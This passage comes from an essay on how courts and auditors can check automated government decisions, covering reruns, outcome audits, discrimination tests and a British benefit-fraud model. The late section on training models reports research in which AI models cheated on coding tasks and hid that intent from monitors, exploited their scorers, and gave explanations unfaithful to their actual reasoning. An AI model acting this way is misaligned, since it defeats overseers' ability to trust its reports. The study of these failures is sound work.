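One objection is that this holds machines to a standard that people can't meet. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by offering a plausible theory about it, much as an outsider would.

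Critics have replied that people can describe some of their thinking accurately, especially when they follow deliberate steps. An official who works through a checklist can explain a decision better than a shopper who picks stockings by feel. But an official who distrusts a claimant because of the claimant's accent may honestly believe that a missing payslip was the reason for the decision. Studies of language models have found similar results.

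The law has never depended much on officials' insight into themselves. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that courts should not question a government minister about how he reached a decision. Judges instead compare the stated reasons with the evidence, and ask about motives only if there are strong signs of bad faith. They saw such signs in 2019, after the Commerce Department said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. Documents showed that the department's head had wanted the question from the start and had gone looking for a reason, and the Court rejected his explanation as contrived.

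The objection is therefore right about introspection, but it doesn't follow that courts should treat a machine's written reasons like an official's. An official who knows she will have to give reasons may decide more carefully, and she risks her job if she lies. If a statistical model refuses a claim and a language model then writes the letter, the need for a letter has no effect on the refusal. A fault in one model can also affect all 20,000 refusals, whereas an official's hidden prejudice affects the cases she handles.

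Machines have one great advantage for a reviewer. Nobody can make an official forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed.

### Running the case again

This test is simple for a fixed rule. The reviewer loads the version of the system that refused the claimant, along with her data, and confirms that it refuses her again. Then the reviewer changes the recorded wage to zero and reruns the system. If it now grants the claim, the wage record made the difference, regardless of the reason given in the letter. The agency must have kept the old version and the original inputs for this to work.

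Changing one fact at a time can mislead a reviewer if a decision has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a claimant's wages and savings are both above the limit. If the reviewer lowers only one of them, the system still refuses her because of the other, so the reviewer might conclude that neither mattered. The reviewer has to change both at once, and a file with ten facts has 1,023 possible combinations to change. Some of these would describe an impossible person, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years' work history, and the system's answer in such a case is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

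Language models add a further difficulty because they may give different answers to the same file. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a claimant's earlier appeal counted against her. The reviewer runs her file 100 times with the appeal mentioned and 100 times without it, and the model refuses her claim 30 times with the appeal and 24 times without. That gap could easily be chance. If the rates were still 30% and 24% after 1,000 runs of each version, chance would be an unlikely explanation. These runs take little computing, but the result would show only that mentioning the appeal made refusal more likely, not that it caused the refusal she received.

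Rerunning a system doesn't show what happens inside it. Interpretability research tries to find that out by tracing the internal activity that leads to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method is valid, but the model had not used it to reach its correct answer.

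Tracing of this kind could in principle catch an unfaithful explanation that sounds sensible, but it is still far from being a routine tool for tribunals. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Tracing also requires access to the model's internal workings, which an agency that rents a model from a vendor normally doesn't have. A judge would need an expert to interpret the results, and the other side's expert might well disagree.

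A reviewer cannot use reruns or interpretability to establish that a reason was true or good enough. If she reran the decision with the claimant's wage changed to zero, she would quickly learn that the wage record had caused the refusal, but somebody would still have to phone the claimant's old employer to confirm that the wage really was zero.

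## Can a reviewer test a machine's outcomes?

A reviewer could find out how often the benefits agency's system is wrong by phoning the former employers of a few hundred refused claimants, even if nobody can explain how the system works. This is an outcome test, which checks whether decisions were correct, or fair across groups, regardless of the grounds for them. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies whose systems have passed audits, but a badly designed outcome test could then lead courts to defer to an agency with a bad system.

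The most direct test is to compare decisions with facts that emerge later. If a claimant's old employer confirms that she left in December, the refusal in March was wrong. When nobody can establish the facts, experts can decide a sample of cases again without knowing what the system decided. Reviewers can also compare results across groups, for example by checking whether the agency refuses migrants more often than citizens, or makes more mistakes in migrants' cases.

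### How many refusals does an auditor need to check?

If each refusal takes half an hour to check, all 20,000 would take 10,000 hours. A random sample of 300 takes 150 hours and should contain about 30 wrong refusals. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of files. With p = 0.1 and n = 300, the auditor can report an error rate of 10%, plus or minus 3.4 percentage points. That means somewhere between about 1,300 and 2,700 wrong refusals. The agency's 1,000 appeals left a range of 600 to 19,600, because claimants chose for themselves whether to appeal.

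Precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of decisions, so a sample of 300 files would be almost as precise for an agency with two million refusals as for one with far fewer. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files. The formula for that margin assumes that every refusal had the same chance of selection, so it doesn't apply if the agency's managers choose the files.

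An auditor who finds no errors can't conclude that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct files in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. After 300 files with no errors, the rate could still be 1%, or 200 of the 20,000 refusals. By the same rule, an AI agent that has made 1,000 payments without a serious mistake might still make a serious mistake in three of every 1,000.

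The calculation also shows how many files an auditor must check to catch a rare fault. About 1% of the agency's grants are mistakes. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor must check 299 files, the smallest n for which 1 − 0.99ⁿ is at least 0.95. Finding one mistake would show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 files.

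Small groups need their own samples. Suppose 5% of the people the agency refused, or 1,000 people, belong to an ethnic minority. A random sample of 300 refusals would include about 15 of them. Finding two mistakes among those 15 would be about as likely if the error rate for the minority's refusals were 10% (a 27% chance) as if it were 20% (a 23% chance). The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from the minority, say another 300 files.

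The overall error rate must still give the minority a weight of only 5%. If the auditor found 60 errors in the minority's 300 files and 28 in 300 files from everyone else, the weighted rate would be about 10%. Pooling the 600 files without this weighting would give about 15%.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The auditor can check a wage record because the claimant either had a job in March or didn't, whatever the agency decided. But an American judge who decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial has to predict, among other things, whether he will come back to court. If the judge detains him, nobody finds out whether he would have come back.

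Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as widespread wherever decisions screen people in or out. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from people it lent money to. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child protection hotline, whose staff learn how a case turned out only if they decided to look into the call.

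Missing outcomes can mislead anyone who trains or tests a model. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on observed outcomes learns only about people a human has already selected. Suppose judges release young defendants only when a parent comes to court, and the data don't record parents. If those released behave well, the model will rate all young defendants as safe, including those with nobody to bring them back to court.

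Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. They relied on the court assigning cases almost at random to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also describes this method.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those released fail to appear. A strict judge releases 80, and 15 fail to appear. Defendants were assigned to the judges by chance, so the two groups should be similar. The researchers use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten failed to appear, detaining all ten would have left 12 failures among 80 people, three fewer than under the strict judge. The researchers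 know every outcome in this comparison because the lenient judge released all 90.

The method can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge, because it provides no evidence about the ten people whom even that judge detained. Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that an algorithm could reduce misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more misconduct. For these larger claims, they had to assume how detained people would have behaved, and they checked whether the results held under more pessimistic assumptions. The direct comparison between judges is sounder evidence.

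Other researchers fill in the missing outcomes from expert agreement. If several experts would all have refused someone, the researchers assume that the bad outcome would have happened. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but if the experts share a prejudice, the researchers will treat prejudiced judgments as real outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method for filling in such outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

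Kleinberg's method also needs people who decide differently, and an automated system normally applies one rule to everybody. The principal would have to create the variation itself, for example by approving a small random share of the loans that its system would refuse. A bank can afford to do this with small loans. Randomly releasing defendants whom the system rates as dangerous is much harder to defend. An agency that decides whom to investigate can create the variation easily, by investigating a few randomly chosen people whom the system would have left alone.

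### Deciding the cases again

Experts who decide cases again must not know what the system decided, or they may agree with it for that reason. If all 300 files in the sample are refusals, the experts will soon guess the system's decisions, so the auditor should mix in some grants. Like the officials who check refusals, the experts need better evidence than the system had, or the auditor will count wrong refusals as right ones.

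Even good experts disagree. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

Such disagreement can badly distort an estimate when mistakes are uncommon. Suppose the experts flag 90% of wrong refusals but also 5% of correct ones. In the sample of 300, they would flag 27 of the 30 wrong refusals and about 13 or 14 of the 270 correct ones. The auditor would report an error rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 10%, and a third of the refusals counted as errors would be correct. Having two experts read each file, and a third settle disagreements, would reduce this problem. The auditor should also report how often the first two disagreed.

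The experts should not know what happened after a decision either. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge decisions made under uncertainty. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the decision worse if they read that the man had died, although the doctor had known the same facts either way. Students who were asked generally said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

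A bad result can be evidence of a bad decision if the reviewer doesn't know what the decider knew, but the students had all the relevant information. A single result is also weak evidence. If 10% of one system's refusals are wrong and 20% of another's are, any particular refusal has a 90% chance of being right in the first system and an 80% chance in the second. One correct refusal therefore barely helps a reviewer tell them apart. With 300 refusals, the difference would be hard to miss.

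For some decisions, no later outcome can show whether they were right. A reviewer can check whether a claimant earned more than $400 a week, but whether $400 is a fair limit depends on how much weight people give to need, cost and the incentive to work. Bail decisions involve both kinds of question. Researchers can estimate how many released defendants will miss their court dates, but they can't determine from data how many missed dates would justify jailing one person who would have come back.

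Suppose the benefits agency also has a hardship fund that can help only 500 of 2,000 applicants. If experts would have chosen a different 500, that doesn't show that the system made mistakes. A reviewer could still check whether the system gave similar applicants similar answers, and whether the money went to the kinds of people the legislature meant to help.

### Comparing groups

An agency can refuse one group more often than another without treating it unfairly, if more people in that group are over the income limit. The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at success rates instead. If a bank lends to minority applicants only when they are exceptionally safe, its minority borrowers should repay more often than its other borrowers. Equal repayment rates would suggest equal treatment.

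But success rates can be equal even when groups are treated differently. Suppose the benefits agency, without saying so, investigates group A's claims when the chance of fraud is at least 30%, and group B's when it is at least 10%.

| | Claims with 20% risk | Claims with 40% risk | Claims with 60% risk | Investigated | Frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 (left alone) | 100 (investigated) | 0 | 100 | 40 |
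| Group B | 50 (investigated) | 0 | 50 (investigated) | 100 | 40 |

The agency finds fraud in 40% of investigations in both groups, so a reviewer who compared success rates would find nothing wrong. Yet it investigates people in group B whose risk is 20%, but not people in group A with the same risk. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The threshold affects people at the margin, but the success rate is an average over everyone the agency investigated.

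An outcome test can also wrongly suggest a double standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance, and each black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance, searches will find contraband 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. The lower success rate looks like discrimination against black drivers, although the police used the same threshold for everyone.

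Simoiu and colleagues found a case in Raleigh, North Carolina, where comparing the success rates of searches appears to give the wrong answer. Police searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which would suggest bias against white drivers. The researchers then built a statistical model that estimates how risk varies within each group and the threshold for each group, meaning how likely a driver must seem to be carrying contraband before police search. The estimated threshold was about 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers instead.

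Across the state's 100 largest local police departments, which had made 4.5 million stops, the estimated thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. The method estimates more quantities than the data directly provide, so it relies on assumptions about how risk varies between departments. Simoiu and colleagues say they can't be certain which test gives the right result for Raleigh, though they give good reasons for preferring theirs.

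A simpler approach is to compare both decision rates and success rates between groups. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) shows that, under an assumption about how risk differs between the groups, at least one of the two comparisons must give the right answer. If they agree, the reviewer can trust the result. Without that assumption, both can be wrong, as in a hypothetical example from Simoiu and colleagues.

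A reviewer may be able to read an automated system's threshold in its settings. That isn't quite enough, since the same score can correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. If a score of 30 means a 30% chance of fraud among younger claimants but only 10% among older ones, a single threshold of 30 subjects older claimants to investigation at a much lower chance of fraud.

Reviewers can also hide a disparity by adjusting for the wrong variable. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders avoid the neighbourhoods where minorities live. A reviewer who compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will miss the discrimination, because the lender discriminates by neighbourhood. The benefits agency could make the same mistake by comparing only people with equally old wage records,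 if the old records are the reason it wrongly refuses one group more often.

### A benefit-fraud model in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published a detailed outcome test of a model it has used since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. These repayable payments support new claimants until their regular benefit starts. The model refers high-risk requests to an official, who decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025, in which the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

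DWP compared how often the model referred people in different groups and how often those referrals were correct. A ratio of 1 means a group had the same likelihood as its comparison group, and DWP regards any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
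| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the most worrying in the table. The model referred them nearly three times as often, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct, so both comparisons suggest that it referred them too readily. (The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the cases.) DWP accepted that the model wasn't working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it. DWP still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", partly because an official makes the decision and a referral typically delays an approved payment by only a day.

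Referrals were about as likely to be correct for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but the model affected the groups unequally because it referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. If it referred ten of every 1,000 UK nationals who applied, and officials refused three of the ten, DWP's ratios imply that it would refer about 23 of every 1,000 non-UK nationals and officials would refuse about seven. About 16 non-UK nationals would therefore be investigated and then paid, compared with seven UK nationals. DWP has said that it will try to reduce this disparity too.

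The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the same model. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA closed its inquiry in August 2026 after confidential discussions satisfied it that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model. It also considered DWP's published assessment and decided that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage. But a model can still produce a ratio of 2.27 when nationality isn't one of its inputs, so checking the inputs isn't enough.

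In DWP's test, officials also examine a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so the department can learn about fraud the model misses. Officials aren't told the risk rating or whether the model made the referral, which makes it harder for them to defer to the model.

The test's main weakness is its definition of "correct". DWP counts a referral as correct if an official refused to pay, so a wrongly refused claimant counts as a success for the model. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official transparency record for the system, says the department trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. If those outcomes were also officials' decisions, and officials were too suspicious of some group, the model would learn to refer too many people from that group, and the test would count those referrals as correct when officials refused to pay. DWP could check for this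 by having independent experts investigate a few hundred of the refusals.

The department also reports that the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than a random sample, but it doesn't give the two rates. The model could be finding fraud in 29% of referrals, compared with 10% of a random sample, or in 2.9%, compared with 1%. In the second case, about 97 of every 100 people referred would not have committed fraud.

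The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could test its Universal Credit anti-fraud model for discrimination by age, but not by any other characteristic protected by equality law. Too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about matters such as race; the department requires answers from at least 70%. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told MPs DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The 70% rule sensibly guards against misleading figures, but it prevents the department from showing that the model treats ethnic groups fairly. The department could follow up a random sample of people who didn't answer.

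It is also unclear whether the model is worth these risks. Trendall found that over three years it led officials to reject about 7,000 requests and directly saved less than £5 million. DWP would not say whether those savings exceeded the cost of the system. The department says its wider controls have prevented much more fraud.

DWP is now testing another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, so nearly four in five people reviewed were being paid correctly. If DWP also reviews a random sample of claims and publishes the actual error rates for both groups, outsiders will be able to see whether the model finds errors more often than random selection does, and who is affected by its mistakes.

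## When should review test reasons, and when outcomes?

An auditor can learn how often the benefits agency wrongly refuses people by phoning 300 former employers, but the calls won't explain the errors. A judge can find out why the system refused one claimant by reading its rule and its log, though these don't show how many other claimants it wrongly refused. Few agencies have the resources to examine both reasons and outcomes thoroughly, and courts have to decide which kind of failure makes a decision unlawful. Judges have traditionally looked at reasons, but Caputo and some others would give more weight to how well a system performs in tests.

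### The case for testing reasons

A claimant can contest only the grounds she knows about, and without knowing them she can't tell what evidence to send. Sales describes an English rule that helps by requiring an authority to give someone the gist of what counts against her when fairness entitles her to comment before a decision. He thinks courts should enforce this rule when a machine makes the decision.

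A tribunal that decides the claim afresh can correct a refusal without anyone knowing the grounds, but only if the claimant appeals. In the example, 1,400 of the 2,000 people wrongly refused never did. Some of them might have appealed if the letter had named an employer they no longer worked for, because they would have seen the mistake. Knowing the grounds matters even more when a decision depends on judgement. A visa applicant given a poor risk rating could send evidence about her whole life without addressing what worried the Home Office.

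A decision can also be unlawful because of the reasons behind it, even if its result was acceptable. In *Venables* (1997), the Home Secretary had set the minimum time in custody for two boys convicted of murder. The House of Lords held that he acted unlawfully by taking account of public demands and newspaper campaigns, although a minister who ignored them might have chosen a similar term.

Review should test reasons even when the outcome was correct, because a bad reason will go on to affect other decisions. Suppose a benefits system refuses everyone from one postcode, and 200 of these people also happen to be over the income limit. All 200 refusals would pass an outcome test, but if 100 of these people lose their jobs next month and claim again, the system will wrongly refuse them. An agency that refuses someone because of her race also wrongs her, even if she didn't qualify. English law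 partly accepts the objection that an agency needn't decide a case again if it will reach the same result. Since 2015, courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error.

Reasons also guide future conduct. Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that giving a reason commits a person to a principle that covers more than the case at hand. An official who writes that wage records more than 60 days old are unreliable has also taken a position on later cases that involve records that old.

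Writing a reason does not commit a language model in this way, and the model may decide the next case quite differently. The agency that sends the letter is still committed. If it refused one claimant because of a recorded wage of $520 and paid another in the same position, either of them can ask it to explain the difference. But somebody has to compare the letters to find that difference, so holding the agency to its reasons depends on checking across many cases, as an outcome test does.

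### The case for testing outcomes

The main argument against relying on stated reasons is that someone can write them after the decision. English judges resist new reasons that an authority produces once a claimant has sued. Sales thinks judges should be somewhat more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, because requiring a system to generate reasons at the time of each decision could slow it down. He thinks judges should still scrutinize those later reasons, especially if the responsible official can't explain why the system decided as it did.

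A signed log can prove when the agency recorded its reasons, but not that those reasons produced the decision. For a fixed rule, a reviewer can largely settle that by rerunning the rule. But a language model can write a rationalisation in the same second as it decides. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models usually failed to mention the hints that had changed their answers.

Testing outcomes also lets a reviewer check results without trusting the decider. The former employer has no interest in whether the benefits system looks good. The reviewer loses this independence if the agency chooses the files or defines what counts as correct. The Department for Work and Pensions did the latter when it treated officials' refusals as proof that its fraud model was right. An auditor can avoid this problem by drawing the sample and using independent experts. But the reviewer needs other evidence when nobody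 ever learns whether the decision was right, as when a judge detains a defendant.

People who favour outcome tests also point out that the purpose of delegating is to get good results. The legislature created the benefit so that people who qualify would receive it, and the system fails to pay about 2.5% of them. If officials wrote excellent letters but failed to pay 10%, about 6,100 more people would go without the money each year, and it would be hard to justify that to them by pointing to better explanations.

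The strongest reply is that people also want fair treatment from a public authority. Sales cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people comply with the law more readily when they think the authorities follow fair procedures, and that perceived fairness influences them more than the outcome does. He also quotes Lord Hoffmann's view that one purpose of a fair hearing is to avoid a "sense of injustice". These are good arguments for hearing people but weaker ones for judging a system by its reasons, because a claimant may accept a mistaken refusal that is courteous and well argued, and so never receive the money she is owed.

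A different reply succeeds. The claimant with the outdated wage record is entitled to a correct decision in her own case, and the agency can't satisfy that by showing that 97.2% of its decisions are correct. However well the system scores on an outcome test, she still needs an appeal body that will look at her evidence.

### People who answer for their reasoning or their results

Psychologists have run experiments on a related question, whether people judge better when they expect to justify how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or when they expect someone to score its accuracy (outcome accountability). Most early results favoured process accountability. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates had participants estimate how likely other people were to hold certain attitudes. Those who expected to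 explain their procedure gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning that things they called 70% likely were closer to being true 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without telling him how to do it.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability often fails to improve thinking and can make it worse. It works best under fairly narrow conditions. People should know before they form an opinion that they will have to account for it, and they should be unable to guess the audience's views. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people decided than in a particular result. These conditions aren't met when an official knows that her manager wants fewer grants, because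 she can write what he wants to read.

Two later studies weaken the case for process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability improved judgement when people could weigh each cue separately and add up the results, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports its null result in its title.

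*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) identifies two flaws in the laboratory work. First, participants in process conditions usually didn't know which procedures the experimenter considered good, so they had to think broadly enough to defend themselves against any criticism. Real organisations publish manuals, and staff can satisfy their managers by following a bad one. Second, the experimenters tended to treat the groups differently. People in process conditions often expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests respect, whereas some people in outcome conditions only got a bonus for being right.

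Patil and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people who answered for their accuracy were less likely to use a simple rule the experimenters had given them. They take this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage people to look for a better method. But in that experiment, *Factors Influencing the Use of a Decision Rule in a Probabilistic Task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), people with a reason to beat the rule did worse than those who just followed it. Looking for a better method helps only if one exists and people get enough feedback to recognise it.

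The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a forecasting tournament that provided plenty of feedback. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people who spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All took a 90-minute course on forecasting methods. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process or both.

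Forecasters in the process condition received a score out of 100 each month. Half of the score was based on activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts, opening news stories and including links in written explanations. For the other half, about 11 fellow forecasters from outside the experiment rated each explanation for its usefulness and its use of the training.

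The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gives the right answer a 75% chance scores 0.125. The table shows the score for each group's averaged forecasts, and the probability that would produce the same score if assigned to the right answer every time.

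| What forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent chance given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Nothing (separate comparison) | 0.411 | 55% |

Forecasters therefore did modestly better under outcome accountability than under process accountability, and the difference was statistically clear and grew over time. The last row is weaker evidence because the researchers recruited those forecasters separately and gave them no training, although training made no significant difference among people held accountable for accuracy.

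Even in the main comparison, the conditions differed in the timing of feedback as well as in whether forecasters were judged on reasons or results. Forecasters in the outcome condition received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those in the process condition received a process score once a month and no detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that critics could attribute the result to faster feedback or to a poor choice of process rules.

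One clear benefit of process accountability was that forecasters under it wrote explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately. Forecasters under the mixed system shared knowledge better than those under pure outcome accountability and forecast better than those under pure process accountability.

Outcome accountability could help officials who check refusals, because an employer can usually tell them whether they were right. Officials hardly ever find out, so the agency would have to call employers about a sample of their decisions and report back to them within weeks. Keeping the written reasons would also be sensible, since a new official can learn from a colleague's explanation but not from a score.

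### Training a model on its steps or its answers

Scores affect a machine through training, not fear. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can reward correct answers or each correct step toward an answer.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school-level maths problems, rewarding either the final answer or the reasoning steps. Rewarding answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding steps, and needed less human marking. But some models reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, and reducing this required feedback on the steps or a scoring model that imitated such feedback. The researchers cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from a previous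 best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, seemed to strengthen the case for checking steps. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to harder, competition-style problems. They trained one scoring model on the steps and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the model trained on final answers did so for 72.4%.

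Developers nevertheless went on to rely heavily on checking answers. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards for correct final answers and a required format, but not for individual steps. Its accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding steps, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and models learned to exploit the program that scored them.

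Rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure good reasoning, so DeepSeek went back to grading the reasoning in mathematical proofs, where the user wants the argument itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one model to find faults in proofs and used its grades to train another to write proofs.

Grading a model's reasoning can also make it less honest. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and wrote in its reasoning that it planned to. When they penalised it for such thoughts, the model learned to leave them out but often kept cheating. The benefits agency could cause the same problem by training its letter-writing model on which letters survive appeals. The letters might become more persuasive without becoming more faithful, and reviewers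 would then be testing reasons that the agency had optimised to pass review.

### A presumption for systems that pass an audit

Caputo wants American courts to rely more on tested performance. Under his "deference to audit", a court would ask whether the agency had completed the Dossier and obtained independent confirmation that it met a defined audit standard. If so, the court would presume that the technical parts of the agency's decisions were reasonable. An agency without such an audit would face more sceptical review.

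He rejects the more familiar approach of having agencies explain each output in ordinary legal terms, because it would reward an agency for telling a good story about the output without showing that the system works. Under his proposal, judges would check that the agency followed the audit procedure, which is the kind of question courts handle well, and auditors would check the system's behaviour. A claimant could defeat the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed, but not just by saying that AI is untrustworthy.

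The benefits system would pass an audit standard that required 95% of all decisions to be correct, because 97.2% are, but it would fail one that required 95% of refusals to be correct, because one refusal in ten is wrong. Under the first standard, a refused claimant would face a presumption in the agency's favour on the decisions that the system gets wrong most often. Whoever writes the standard will therefore decide many later cases in advance, and should set separate limits for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants.

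Sales suggests the opposite presumption. If an authority can't explain through evidence how its system works, he thinks courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and have an official make it again. If the opaque model that correctly refused a man earning $900 a week had passed its audit, Caputo's court would start by presuming that the refusal was reasonable, but a court that followed Sales could start by presuming that it was unlawful.

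Caputo's presumption seems better for a question such as income, provided that a tribunal can still examine the person's payslips. Retaking a correct decision by hand would take up an official's time without changing the result. Sales's presumption is better when officials must judge whether someone is of good character or a danger to the community. Sales doubts that AI is suited to such judgements, and auditors would have no agreed right answers to test it against.

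Even when a claimant proves that a system is faulty, Caputo warns against automatically cancelling all its decisions, because that could create uncertainty for people the fault never affected. A court could instead order the benefits agency to repair its wage checks and reopen only the refusals that relied on old records.

### When an update changes the rule

An audit covers only the version of the system that the auditors tested. Caputo's rule for material model changes is meant to catch later versions that behave differently, such as the update that raised the benefits agency's refusals from 20,000 to 24,000 a year. He wants the agency to decide in advance how large a change in results should normally trigger the rule.

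The agency might reply that more people who didn't qualify applied this year. It can check by running the new version on last year's 100,000 claims. If the new version refuses 24,000 of those, the update caused the rise.

The extra refusals can't mostly be improvements. Only 18,800 of last year's claimants didn't qualify (the 18,000 whom the old version rightly refused and the 800 it wrongly paid). If the new version refuses 24,000, at most 18,800 of those refusals can be right, so at least 5,200 must be wrong, compared with 2,000 before. A reviewer can work this out without reading any reasons, but needs a reliable estimate of how many claimants qualified, which has to come from an earlier outcome audit.

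An update can change many decisions without changing the total. It might pay 3,000 people whom the old version refused and refuse 3,000 whom it paid, leaving the total at 20,000. So Caputo also asks whether an update changes the factors behind decisions, because people would then need to present their cases differently. He suggests running a fixed set of test cases before and after the update and using interpretability tools to look for a shift in reasoning. The agency can start more simply by counting the test cases whose results changed.

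This trigger has to fit existing American law. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that judges can't require public consultation on changes to an agency's interpretation of a rule when Congress hasn't required it. Caputo answers that an update that in substance amends a rule should go through the existing procedure for amendments. This is persuasive when an update causes 4,000 extra refusals. It is harder to apply to small updates that each change a few hundred results, so the agency should also compare every new version with the one the auditors last tested.

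Giving notice also delays an update. If the update would correctly pay 1,500 people who were refused under the old version, the delay would cost them money. The agency could reasonably install such an update at once and explain it afterwards, but give notice before installing any update that would lead to more refusals.

### The duty to find out whether the system works

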